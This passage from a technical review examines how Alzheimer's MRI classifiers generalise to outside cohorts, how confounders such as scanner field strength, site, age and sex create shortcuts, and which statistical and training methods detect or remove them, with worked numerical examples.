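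*LoV3D* (2026) tested its model on outside cohorts without retraining it. On MIRIAD, accuracy was 95.4% per scan. The model labelled all 346 dementia scans correctly but classed 24 of the 177 control scans as MCI, so its specificity was 86%. The paper calls these errors an artefact of using a three-class model for a two-class task, but in a clinic each would be a false alarm. On AIBL, where the model had to separate CN, MCI and dementia, accuracy was 82.9% and balanced accuracy 74.2%. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* reports that an MRI classifier also generalised well to a population that differed in age and ethnicity. Such a population is a better test for shortcuts based on age or ancestry than a cohort that resembles ADNI.

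### A shifted threshold

A second version of Lu and colleagues' network gives a real example of scores that shift while the AUC holds up. They trained it on ordinary T1-weighted images in place of grey matter maps, with these results:

| | ADNI, held-out sites | OASIS, clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| Sensitivity | 76.6% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 91.2% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 83.9% | 81.1% |
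| AUC | 0.928 | 0.940 |

Accuracy fell by almost 14 points while the AUC rose slightly. Specificity fell by 21 points although Lu and colleagues had selected controls with good test scores, so the network probably gave higher scores to OASIS scans in general. The old threshold then labelled too many people as patients. This reduced accuracy sharply because 986 of the 1,123 OASIS scans came from controls. Balanced accuracy changed little because sensitivity rose by nearly as much as specificity fell.

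A higher threshold would correct much of this. A hospital could choose one using scans of local people whose diagnosis it already knows, but it would then have to test it on other people. The shift still suggests that something about the images affects the score. Differences in brightness or contrast are a likely cause, because the version with grey matter maps lost only three points of specificity on the same OASIS controls.

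### Matching the people before comparing the scores

If two cohorts differ in many ways, researchers can look for people in the second who resemble those in the first. Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models*, using ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a European cohort whose scan protocol was based on ADNI's. Among people with MCI, the two cohorts differed significantly in 136 of 200 measurements. Education differed most, averaging 15.9 years in ADNI and 10.0 in AddNeuroMed.

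Their model, a set of decision trees, estimated a person's risk of dementia over time from 32 inputs, including 24 brain volumes, cognitive tests, genes, age and the diagnosis at the start. They measured its performance with the C-index, the probability that, of two people, the one who develops dementia sooner has the higher estimated risk. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.83 in ADNI and 0.81 among 244 AddNeuroMed participants.

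To find AddNeuroMed participants comparable to those in ADNI, the researchers fitted a second model that estimated how likely someone was to belong to ADNI, given their age, sex, education, MMSE score and number of copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of AD. They kept only participants whose estimate was close to that of someone in ADNI. In this subset, which averaged 164 people, the C-index rose to about 0.88.

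Birkenbihl and colleagues conclude that differences between cohorts can strongly affect external validation. That is plausible, but the rise in C-index after matching is weak evidence for it. Only 20 people in the matched subset developed dementia, which gives the C-index a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The team repeated the matching 100 times, but always drew on the same few patients. The matched score is also higher than the 0.83 in ADNI. If matching only removed the differences between the cohorts, the score should return to about 0.83, so either the subset was easier to predict or the score was high by chance.

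The small drop from 0.83 to 0.81 is also weak evidence about image classifiers. In the original model's development cohort, 39% of people with MCI and 4% of those without impairment later developed dementia. Predicting dementia from group alone would give an AUC of about 0.70. Much of the model's success in a new cohort could therefore come from the diagnosis and the cognitive tests, which do not depend on the scanner.

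### Cohorts that may not be independent

An outside dataset is only useful if it contains different people. Deenadayalan and colleagues tested their slice classifier on OASIS without retraining it, and accuracy fell to 71.2%, from 95.9% in their main test on Kaggle slices. They attribute the drop to differences between the datasets. But the two datasets seem likely to share some of the same brains, in which case new people can't explain the whole drop. The OASIS slices also came from a different range of positions in the brain and were prepared differently, and either difference could make a network that had memorised particular images fail.

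*ConvNeXt–KAN* tests transfer in the opposite direction, from OASIS to a Kaggle collection with the same four labels. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 61.6% on 292 images. The paper describes the Kaggle images as showing different people under different imaging conditions, but readers cannot easily check this if the collection has no person identifiers. A drop between two datasets of uncertain origin shows that a classifier is fragile, but gives little evidence of whether scanners, image preparation or patients caused the drop.

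### How often researchers test elsewhere

Lu and colleagues cite three earlier reviews in which 2 of 81, 0 of 16 and 6 of 114 studies had tested on an independent dataset. In the later review by Young and colleagues, 15.9% of studies had done so. Testing on independent datasets has probably become more common, but these reviews chose their studies differently, so the numbers do not form a reliable trend.

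Newer network designs have not removed the obstacles to such tests. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Afifi, Elgendy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 studies that used transformers. It reports widespread problems with reproducibility and little work on progression from MCI to AD. Other teams can't easily test a classifier on their own patients if they can't rebuild it. Bron and colleagues and Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their trained models.

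The studies by Wen, Bron, Lu, Birkenbihl and Yu and their colleagues all used existing collections, in which the diagnoses were already known. Birkenbihl and colleagues write that a successful external test should be followed by a prospective clinical study, assessment by a regulator, and an analysis of whether the benefit to patients justifies the cost.

In a prospective study, researchers would fix the network and its threshold in advance, scan everyone referred to the participating clinics, and record the network's result before the doctors reach a diagnosis. They would have to include people with other dementias and people with blurred scans. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, they would need roughly 200 people with AD. For MCI, they would also have to wait several years to learn who progresses, and by then some clinics may have replaced their scanners.

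## Tests that show whether a classifier relies on a confounder

A classifier may do badly in a new clinic because it relied on a confounder, because the patients there have milder disease, or because it needs a different threshold. Researchers can test for reliance on a confounder more directly, often with data they already have. The simplest tests take minutes with a spreadsheet, while the most demanding one described here required training 125 networks.

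### A baseline without the scan

The easiest test is to predict the diagnosis from the suspected confounders alone. A team fits a simple model to age, sex, field strength and site in its training set, then scores it on the same test set as the network. The result is the score achievable without the brain scans. In the sample of Petersen and colleagues, for example, field strength alone gives 62.8% for pMCI against sMCI.

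The model used to test for confounding needs to be flexible enough to capture nonlinear patterns. In the *Neuro-Duo-MIL* sample, most controls were in their seventies, while people with AD were more often younger or older. A regression that assumed that risk rises steadily with age could miss this pattern, but a decision tree would detect it, and a CNN could too.

A baseline near 50% is reassuring, because a variable that doesn't predict the diagnosis can't raise the score by itself. A high baseline is harder to interpret. If field strength alone scores 63% and a network scores 72%, the network may depend heavily on field strength or ignore it completely, so the nine-point difference does not measure what anatomy contributed. The baseline can also test only variables that were recorded correctly, and contrast agent was not in the Paris hospital files.

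### Errors within each group

A team can also split its test results by scanner or age band and calculate sensitivity and specificity for each group. This requires only the network's prediction, the true diagnosis and the confounder's value for each person. If the network relies on field strength as a shortcut, for example, its sensitivity should be higher and its specificity lower at 1.5 T.

Small groups make the results imprecise. Bhat and colleagues' test set had only 24 people with AD scanned at 1.5 T, so a sensitivity of 75% among them would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The test also doesn't show whether a difference comes from a shortcut, noisier images or older controls.

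### Matched and reversed test sets

Researchers can rebalance the test set so that the confounder no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the sample of 514 people with MCI, 184 of the 254 with pMCI had a 1.5 T scan, compared with 122 of the 260 with sMCI. A team could balance the two field strengths within each group. For pMCI, it would keep all 70 people scanned at 3 T and a random 70 of those scanned at 1.5 T. For sMCI, it would keep all 122 people scanned at 1.5 T and a random 122 of those scanned at 3 T.

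Half of each group now has a 1.5 T scan. The rule that predicts pMCI for every 1.5 T scan is right for 70 of 140 people with pMCI and 122 of 244 with sMCI, so its balanced accuracy falls from 62.8% to 50%. Its balanced accuracy is 50% whenever the same share *s* of each group has a 1.5 T scan, because its sensitivity is then *s*, its specificity is 1 − *s*, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the two.

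A reversed test set makes 1.5 T scans more common among people with sMCI than among people with pMCI. Keeping 62 of the 1.5 T scans in the pMCI group and 46 of the 3 T scans in the sMCI group, along with all the scans of the rarer kind, roughly swaps the two groups' original proportions. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues used reversed test sets to check for a sex shortcut.

The field-strength rule can be compared with two hypothetical networks. One uses only anatomy and has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% at both field strengths. The other also uses field strength, and has 85% sensitivity and 60% specificity at 1.5 T, but 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity at 3 T.

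| Balanced accuracy | All 514 people | Matched test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field strength only | 62.8% | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Anatomy only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Anatomy and field strength | 75.7% | 72.5% | 69.3% |

The network that uses field strength looks slightly better on the original data. On the matched set it is only 2.5 points worse, even though its sensitivity differs by 25 points between the two magnets. Matching measures how much the imbalance inflated the overall score, which can be a small amount even when the result depends on the scanner for many individual patients. With 140 and 244 people, the margin of error is also about five points, larger than the 2.5-point difference. The errors within each group would reveal this shortcut more clearly.

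Matching by discarding people also wastes data, in this case 130 scans. A team can keep them by calculating sensitivity and specificity at each field strength, then averaging each measure across the two strengths.

A classifier can perform worse on the reversed set without using a shortcut. People with stable MCI were more impaired in ADNI's first phase, so those scanned at 1.5 T are probably harder to tell from people who progress. If an anatomy-only network had a specificity of 65% for stable people scanned at 1.5 T and 80% for those scanned at 3 T, its overall specificity would fall from 73% to 69% on the reversed set. A field-strength shortcut should raise sensitivity at 1.5 T, whereas an anatomy-only network's sensitivity need not differ between field strengths.

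### A formal test of independence

A network's predictions can correlate with the confounder even if the network doesn't rely on it. A larger share of the people scanned at 1.5 T progressed, so the anatomy-only network in the example would label 55% of them pMCI, compared with 42% of those scanned at 3 T.

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposed a test that allows for this. The null hypothesis of his partial confounder test is that predictions are independent of the confounder among people with the same true label:

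P(ŷ, c | y) = P(ŷ | y) × P(c | y)

Here y is the true label, ŷ the network's output and c the confounder. The test first estimates how the confounder depends on the label. It then makes shuffled copies of the confounder by repeatedly pairing people at random and swapping some pairs' values. The odds of a swap depend on how plausible the new values would be given each person's diagnosis.

If one person with pMCI was scanned at 1.5 T and one with sMCI at 3 T, swapping their field strengths gives each a value less typical of their diagnosis, so the odds of a swap are (0.276 × 0.469) / (0.724 × 0.531), or about 1 to 3. For two people with the same diagnosis, the odds are even. After many rounds, the shuffled copies keep the link between field strength and diagnosis but lose any additional link between field strength and the predictions.

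The test then calculates R², a measure of how strongly two variables are associated, between the predictions and the real confounder, and between the predictions and each shuffled copy. The p-value is the share of copies with an R² at least as high as the real confounder's. For the field-strength rule, the real R² is 1, which practically no shuffled copy would match.

The procedure requires no retraining and makes no assumption about the distribution of the network's scores, but it does need a reasonable model of how the confounder depends on the diagnosis. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Shah and Peters proved that no test can control false alarms and have useful power for every possible distribution. In Spisak's simulations, false alarms stayed at the intended rate except with extremely skewed data. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative, produced too many false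 alarms even when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution.

With 1,000 people, the test had at least 94% power to detect a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for power to reach 75–98%. Many AD test sets are closer to 100 people, so a non-significant result is often weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the confounder.

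Spisak tried the test on functional MRI from people without AD. He trained an autism classifier on 866 people from ABIDE, and its predictions were more closely associated with the imaging centre (R² = 0.17) than with the diagnosis (R² = 0.13). The test rejected independence of the predictions from both centre and head motion. In the Human Connectome Project, a model that predicted intelligence gave higher estimates to people scanned later in the study, so the scanning date can also act as a confounder.

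The companion full confounder test instead uses the null hypothesis that the confounder accounts for the entire association between predictions and labels. If both tests give a small p-value, the confounder influences the predictions but does not explain all of their accuracy. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank data, used both tests.

If a network's scores depend on a confounder among people with the same diagnosis, that does not prove the network uses a shortcut, because those people can differ in tissue loss. A network that measured only the hippocampus, which shrinks with age, would give older people higher scores within each diagnosis, and the partial confounder test would find a dependence on age. That dependence matters to older people who receive false alarms, but the network would not be using age to predict the diagnosis. The same problem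 applies to field strength because ADNI changed its recruitment.

Testing within narrower groups, such as people with the same diagnosis and similar MMSE scores, would help only partly, because cognitive scores are only loosely related to tissue loss. Hippocampal volume is more closely related, but the scanner affects that measurement too. Comparing scans from the ADNI participants who were scanned at both field strengths would be a cleaner test.

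Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, also use permutation tests to quantify confounding. They recommend measuring the bias before choosing which variables to adjust for, because adjusting for every recorded variable can do harm.

### Encoding a confounder and using it

Researchers can also test the network's features, the list of numbers that the layer just before the output produces for each scan. They freeze the network and train one new layer, called a probe, to predict the confounder from these features. If the probe succeeds, the features encode the confounder.

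In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues probed the features of a classifier that recognised Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy. They used the same 41-site collection as in their study of site recognition. The probes identified the site for 71% of test scans, the scanner model for 79% and the person's sex for 75%. The result for sex is weaker than it looks because 65% of the people in the test set were men. The probe recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women.

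Souza and colleagues then looked for evidence that the classifier used this information. The share of people with Parkinson's differed between sites and scanners, but not between the sexes. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between true and predicted diagnosis ran through the probe's prediction of site. This indirect effect was about as large as the direct effect (1.50 indirect, 1.49 direct). For scanners, the indirect effect was smaller (0.73 indirect, 2.00 direct).

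This result suggests that the classifier relies on site, but the probe and the disease classifier use the same features. The probe may assign a brain with clear signs of Parkinson's to a site with many Parkinson's patients, in which case the test would mistake an effect of disease for an effect of site.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, argue that finding an attribute encoded in a network's features is poor evidence that the network uses it. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and, as a second task, to predict age. By varying how strongly the age task encouraged or discouraged the shared layers from encoding age, they produced 125 networks whose features encoded age to very different degrees. If age is a shortcut, the networks that encode it more strongly should also have error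 rates that vary more with patients' ages.

Networks that predicted age more accurately performed more unevenly across ages when the researchers selected training data in which people with fluid were about 11 years older on average (rank correlation −0.67 between the error in predicting age and the unevenness of the results). This did not happen when they balanced the ages. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 47% per decade of patients' age after training on the biased data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

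The same study shows that different error rates across groups don't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut either. A network for skin conditions missed acne more often in older people, and people with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients. But changing how strongly the network encoded age had no clear effect on this difference in error rates (p = 0.07).

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect that makes performance less equal without improving it considerably. On ordinary ADNI data, relying on field strength improves the score, so it might not count as a shortcut under this definition. A team testing an AD classifier would therefore have to measure the improvement on a matched test set.

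Brown and colleagues make the stronger argument. Rahbar's success with heavily shrunken scans suggests that a scan contains so much information about its origin that many networks will retain some of it. Probing an untrained network for comparison would show how much of the encoding is related to learning the diagnosis.

Running many detectors at once does not establish whether a classifier relies on a confounder. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on artificial features with a planted shortcut. Three always reported a shortcut, even when there was none, and four never did, however strong it was, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods flagged sex, but only three to five of ten did once the researchers excluded the three that always reported a shortcut.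 The framework also counts a shortcut as present whenever features reveal an attribute among people with the same label, which defines encoding rather than reliance.

### Artificial brains with a known clue

It is hard to check whether a test gave the right answer on real scans, because nobody knows every clue they contain. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) therefore generated 2,002 artificial T1-weighted scans. They started from an average brain and deformed it slightly for each simulated person. In half of the images they also deformed the left insula, a fold of cortex, to represent a disease.

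The confounder was an additional deformation, present in 70% of the images with disease and 30% of those without. It was next to the diseased region in one version of the dataset, in the opposite hemisphere in another, and absent from a third. The simulated people and their disease were identical in all three versions, so any difference between the trained networks came from the confounder.

| | No clue | Clue near the disease | Clue far from the disease |
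|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Sensitivity, images with clue | 85.4% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Sensitivity, images without clue | 86.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Specificity, images with clue | 84.7% | 73.2% | 80.6% |
| Specificity, images without clue | 83.6% | 92.2% | 91.4% |

(In the "no clue" column, the groups are the same simulated people, but none of their images contains the clue.)

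The biased networks' overall accuracy was only two or three points higher, but a team that checked only that measure would have preferred them. The errors within each group show that these networks relied on the shortcut. On a matched test set, the network trained with the nearby clue would have a balanced accuracy of about 83%, slightly below that of the network trained without any clue.

Stanley and colleagues also tried to remove the clue from what the network had learned, training it until it could predict the clue's presence no better than chance. For the nearby clue, sensitivity still differed by about 12 points between images with and without it, and the false-positive rate differed by about 16 points. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a shortcut is gone, although a newly trained probe might have found what was left.

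*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) reports a later simulation in which, again, the network did not necessarily use a clue that it encoded more strongly. When several clues were present, changes in brightness influenced shortcut learning more than changes in shape. This is worrying because differences between scanners affect noise and contrast.

A test should at least work on artificial brains, but that does not show it will work on real scans. The simulation tool can produce only local deformations or brightness artefacts, while real datasets contain many interacting biases, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

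### Locating a sex shortcut in ADNI

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tested their method, OSCAR, on real ADNI scans in which they had created a sex imbalance. They trained the network under examination on 174 female and 4 male controls, and on 2 women and 140 men with AD. They trained a second network to diagnose AD from a far more balanced group, and a third to recognise sex.

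OSCAR compares the three networks' heat maps. It divides the brain into 95 regions, ranks them by average importance in each test scan, and takes each region's median rank across all the scans. It then regresses the examined network's ranks and the sex network's ranks on those of the balanced network, and correlates the residuals. A high correlation means that the examined network relies more than the balanced one on regions that the sex network uses.

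The correlation was 0.89. This is stronger evidence than similar figures from the group's earlier experiment on sex and race, because regression avoids the spurious correlation that subtracting a shared baseline creates. The measured correlation fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced. A probe for sex performed almost as well on the balanced network (AUC 0.76) as on the most biased one (AUC 0.79).

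The balanced network is only an approximate reference, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. If its heat map shows the disease pattern imprecisely, some of that pattern will remain in the other two maps and add to their correlation. The ADNI result seems to rest on one training run per network, since the repeated runs used photographs of faces. Knowing where a shortcut is in the brain may not help much in identifying it. The sex network relied partly on the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, so a region that helps a network predict sex can also show signs of the disease.

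The training data had so few counterexamples that the experiment shows only that OSCAR can detect an extreme shortcut, so it doesn't establish that ordinary ADNI classifiers have one. A team that can train a good network on balanced data might just use that network. OSCAR is more useful when balancing the data would discard a lot of it and the team wants to know whether they need to balance it.

### What reporting rules ask for

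Journals and reviewers have several checklists for medical AI studies. Under CLAIM, the one for medical imaging, researchers should report details of the dataset, image preparation and data split, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. Its 2024 criteria, as listed in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, include the scanning protocol, how researchers assigned data to each part of the split, and the level at which the parts are separate, such as person or image.

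Chen and colleagues discuss a comparison of 15 network designs on 3,134 scans from 639 ADNI participants. The paper reporting the comparison openly states that visits by the same person could fall in both the training and the test data. This disclosure lets readers discount the results, but the comparison still can't show how well the networks would classify new people.

A study can also meet most of the CLAIM checklist while omitting information relevant to confounding. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental studies, found that the studies met between 67.5% and 82.5% of the checklist's items. None had tested its classifier on outside data. None had reported patients' characteristics separately for each part of the data split either, so readers could not check whether the patients in each part were comparable.

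TRIPOD+AI, introduced in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is a reporting guideline for prediction models in general, and STARD-AI is one for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI is meant for judging a study's risk of bias, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, which describes the plans for both the TRIPOD and PROBAST tools. Chen and colleagues want AD studies to examine whether performance is stable across centres, scanners and groups of patients.

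A team can list its scanners and describe its data split, as the CLAIM checklist recommends, without running a confounder-only baseline or a matched test. It could largely fill this gap with a simple table that gives, for each combination of diagnosis and scanner, the number of people in the test set and how many the network classified correctly. Readers could then calculate the baseline, the errors within each group and the matched score themselves.

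## Methods for removing confounding and what they cost

A team whose classifier relies on a confounder can change which people it trains on, correct the brain measurements, or train the network to ignore the confounder. Each option has a drawback, usually a smaller dataset or a weaker disease signal.

### Matching and weighting

A team can match its training set the same way it would match a test set, by dropping people until the confounder is equally common among patients and controls. In the ADNI sample of 514 people with MCI, dropping 92 of the 138 people with stable MCI who were scanned at 3 T would make 1.5 T scans about as common in the stable group as in the group that progressed. This would shrink the sample by 18%, to 422 people.

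Weighting keeps everyone and makes errors on rare combinations of diagnosis and scanner count for more during training. Each person's weight is:

w = (N_diagnosis × N_scanner) / (N_all × N_both)

Here N_diagnosis is the number of people with that person's diagnosis, N_scanner the number scanned at the same field strength, N_both the number who share both, and N_all the whole sample. Field strength and diagnosis are unrelated in the weighted sample. For example, the 70 people with pMCI scanned at 3 T each get a weight of (254 × 208) / (514 × 70), or 1.47, while the 184 scanned at 1.5 T each get 0.82.

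Uneven weights also lose some information, because the result depends more on fewer people. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this loss. It is 479 here, so weighting loses less information than matching. The advantage shrinks when a combination is very rare. If one patient is given the weight of 50, a network may memorise that patient's scan.

Both methods get harder with each added confounder. Two field strengths, two sexes, three manufacturers and four age bands make 48 combinations, so a sample of 514 people averages about 11 per combination. Some combinations will contain only patients or only controls.

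Hospital archives have even more confounders. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2022), Leming, Das and Im list the scanning sites at Massachusetts General Hospital. One site made 196 scans of people with AD and 98 of controls, while another made 958 scans of people with AD and 5,468 of controls. In an earlier study, *Construction of a confounder-free clinical MRI dataset* (2022), the same researchers selected matched scans from the hospital's parent group to classify three stages of AD. They found that unmatched hospital data could produce artificial gains in accuracy.

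Their later results suggest how large such gains can be. An ordinary network correctly classified 72.4% of 20,857 test scans, but only 57.9% of 4,699 scans from people over 55 whose ages matched between the groups. Part of that drop comes from the change in group sizes. The matched groups were equal in size, so chance accuracy was 50%. About three quarters of the training scans came from controls, and if the full test set had a similar mix, labeling everyone healthy would have scored about 75% on it.

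Matching can also raise a test score without improving the classifier. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that selecting people by their confounders may remove those who are hardest to classify. Teams should therefore report whom they dropped and compare classifiers on the same matched test set.

### Regressing confounders out of measurements

Regression keeps all participants and changes their measurements. For each measurement x, such as hippocampal volume, the team fits a straight line that predicts x from the confounder c, then keeps only what the line does not explain:

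x_corrected = x − (a + b × c)

Suppose the line predicts a hippocampal volume of 7.0 cm³ at age 70 and a loss of 0.05 cm³ per year after that. It predicts 6.5 cm³ at age 80, so an 80-year-old with a volume of 6.2 cm³ gets a corrected value of −0.3 cm³. With several confounders, the formula has one slope for each.

If patients are older than controls, the correction depends on whose data are used to fit the line. Suppose that ageing reduces everyone's volume by 0.05 cm³ per year and AD reduces it by another 1.0 cm³. Patients average 80 years and controls 70, the groups are equal in size, and ages within each have a standard deviation of five years. A line fitted to everyone has a slope of −0.10 cm³ per year, twice the true effect of age, because the slope includes some of the disease's effect. The correction then removes 1.0 cm³ of the 1.5 cm³ difference between the groups, leaving 0.5 cm³,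 half of the disease effect.

A line fitted to controls alone has the correct slope of −0.05 and leaves the full 1.0 cm³. This works only if the controls cover the patients' age range. If no control is older than 75, the correction for an 85-year-old patient depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

The team should estimate a and b from the training participants and apply the same values to the test participants, as Hamdan and colleagues did. A clinic would have to do the same because it can't refit the line for each new patient.

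### ComBat and the loss of real differences

ComBat extends regression to scanners and sites. Geneticists developed it to remove differences between laboratory batches, and brain researchers now apply it to volumes and cortical thickness. It assumes that a scanner can shift a measurement up or down and can also stretch or compress the differences between people:

Y = α + γ + β × k + δ × ε

Y is the measured value and α the overall average. The site shift is γ, and δ is the site scale. The term β × k contains the effects of characteristics that the team wants to keep, such as age and sex, and ε is what remains of the person's individual difference. ComBat estimates these quantities and then computes:

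Y_harmonised = (Y − α − β × k − γ) / δ + α + β × k

Suppose the expected volume for someone's age and sex is 6.5 cm³, and their scanner adds 0.3 cm³ and exaggerates differences from the expected volume by a factor of 1.25. A measured volume of 6.3 cm³ is 0.5 cm³ below the 6.8 cm³ expected from that scanner. Dividing this difference by 1.25 gives 0.4 cm³, and subtracting that from 6.5 cm³ gives a harmonised volume of 6.1 cm³.

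γ and δ are hard to estimate for sites with few participants. ComBat therefore assumes that a site's effects on different measurements are similar, and pulls each estimate towards the site's general pattern. This helps at small sites, but can give misleading estimates if the scanner distorts one region much more than the rest.

Wachinger and colleagues tested several corrections by repeating their experiment in which a program tries to identify the study a scan came from. They used only brain volumes from healthy people, and checked whether the corrected volumes still showed the ventricles growing and the hippocampus shrinking with age.

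| Correction | Scans assigned to the right study | Link between volumes and age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | Present |
| Same mean and spread at every site | 43% | Almost gone |
| ComBat, site only | 42% | Largely lost |
| ComBat, keeping age and sex | 50% | Correlation changed by 0.04 |
| ComBat, also removing scanner type and a shared pattern | 45% | Slightly stronger |

The two corrections that made it hardest to tell which study a scan came from also removed much of the biological variation. If one study scans young people and another scans old people, giving both the same average ventricle size erases a real difference. Preserving the effects of age and sex avoids this, but the program can then still identify the source study of half of the scans. Some of that accuracy reflects real differences between participants, because age and sex alone are enough to identify the study for 37.9%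 of scans. But volumes indicate age only roughly, so the program should identify fewer than 37.9% from perfectly harmonised volumes.

The last version removed the main pattern of variation shared by all the volumes, which produced the improvement from 50% to 45%. Also removing manufacturer and field strength made no difference. Removing the shared pattern is risky for AD because that pattern could be the tissue loss itself. Wachinger and colleagues recommend this step only for conditions that affect a few brain structures, and advanced AD shrinks many. The experiment included only healthy people, so it does not measure how much of the disease signal any version would remove.

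In a second test, harmonisation significantly reduced errors when a program estimated the ages of people from a study it had not trained on. If harmonisation also preserved age-related differences in this test, it used the ages the program had to predict, so the improvement may be partly circular.

ComBat has two further limits for deep learning. It works on a list of measurements, whereas a CNN usually receives the whole image. It also has no γ or δ for a scanner that was not in the data used to fit it, so a new hospital must first supply scans from enough local people to estimate them.

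### Adversarial training

Adversarial methods work inside the network. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, divide it into three parts. The first turns a scan into a list of features, the second predicts the diagnosis from those features, and the third, the adversary, tries to predict the confounder from them. The combined loss is:

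L = L_diagnosis + λ × corr²(c, ĉ)

L_diagnosis is high when the predicted diagnoses are wrong. The second term is the squared correlation between the true confounder c and the adversary's estimate ĉ. Training alternates between improving the adversary, which raises this correlation, and adjusting the features to lower it while keeping the diagnosis predictable from them. λ sets how much lowering the correlation counts, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.

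One method trains the adversary to predict age from the network's features using controls only. If patients are older on average, any feature that marks the disease also predicts age in the full sample, so the loss would penalise the network for learning to detect the disease. Among controls, a feature can predict age only through normal ageing.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on AD. Their closest example is detecting HIV infection from T1-weighted scans, where the 122 patients averaged 51 years and the 223 controls 45. On an age-matched subset, balanced accuracy rose from 68.4% for an ordinary CNN to 74.2%. Sensitivity rose from 52.5% to 75.4%, which implies that specificity fell from about 84% to 73%, so the method detected many more patients but also raised more false alarms. Younger patients benefited most. The ordinary network detected only 36.3% of them, apparently because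 it associated youth with being a control, while the corrected network detected 62.7%.

A newly trained probe predicted the controls' ages with a correlation of 0.95 from the ordinary network's features, but only 0.12 from the corrected features. This is a stricter test than checking whether the original adversary fails, though a different kind of probe might still recover some information about age.

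In another of their experiments, which predicted the sex of adolescents with puberty as the confounder, accuracy depended heavily on which people were used to train the adversary. On a matched subset, the ordinary network had a balanced accuracy of 87.3%. Training the adversary on everyone lowered this to 83.3%, while training it only on boys raised it to 88.5%. Boys were the better choice because they covered the full range of pubertal stages.

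Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, apply the idea to scanners. Each round of training has three steps. The network first improves at its main task, then a scanner classifier learns to recognise the machine from the features, and finally the features change to confuse that classifier. The last step minimises a confusion loss, which for N scanners is:

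L_confusion = −(1/N) × Σ log p_n

Here p_n is the probability the classifier assigns to scanner n. With two scanners, the loss is 1.20 when the classifier assigns 90% to one and 10% to the other, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when it assigns 50% to each.

Training the main task and removing scanner information in separate steps lets a team use different people for each. Scans without a diagnosis can still help remove scanner information, and the team can restrict that step to a matched subset while training the main task on everyone. Dinsdale and colleagues report removing scanner information with negligible loss of performance, but their tasks were estimating age and outlining tissue. In AD datasets where the scanner also predicts the diagnosis, it may be harder to remove scanner information without also removing information about the diagnosis.

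Leming and colleagues tested adversarial training on AD. They trained their network, MUCRAN, on 17,076 scans made at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019, and tried to remove 11 confounders at once, including age, sex, marital status and the scanner's radio frequency, which is proportional to field strength. They trained the adversary to predict the true values of all 11, and the rest of the network to output the correct diagnosis and a single constant value for each confounder. Afterwards, the adversary could predict none of the confounders much better than chance.

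The researchers trained ten copies of MUCRAN and also reported accuracy for only the scans where the copies agreed strongly. They compared MUCRAN with an ordinary network and with one trained to predict the confounders as well as the diagnosis. The table gives the results for people over 55, with equal numbers of age-matched patients and controls.

| Network | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, scans with agreement | Share of scans with agreement |
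|---|---|---|---|
| MUCRAN | 58.1% | 75.3% | 18% |
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 67.4% | 28% |
| Trained to predict confounders | 57.2% | 61.8% | 35% |

When all scans were included, removing the confounders made no measurable difference, and all three networks did only slightly better than chance. MUCRAN's eight-point advantage appears only after the scans with uncertain predictions are excluded for each network, and MUCRAN had the most scans excluded. A fairer comparison would use the 18% of scans on which the ordinary network's copies agreed most strongly. Its accuracy on those scans would probably be higher than 67.4%, which would narrow the gap.

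A classifier that is confident about only some scans could still be useful if doctors knew when to ignore it. MUCRAN was right for 645 (75%) of the 857 scans on which it gave a confident answer, and for about 54% of the rest. Its best result, 90.9% on scans made before 2019 at hospitals outside the group, comes from only 66 scans.

Poor labels may explain part of the low accuracy. Leming and colleagues counted people as having AD if they took one of four dementia drugs or had a certain diagnostic code. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for other dementias. The paper gives the code as G35, which is multiple sclerosis in the international classification, but this is presumably a misprint for G30, the code for AD.

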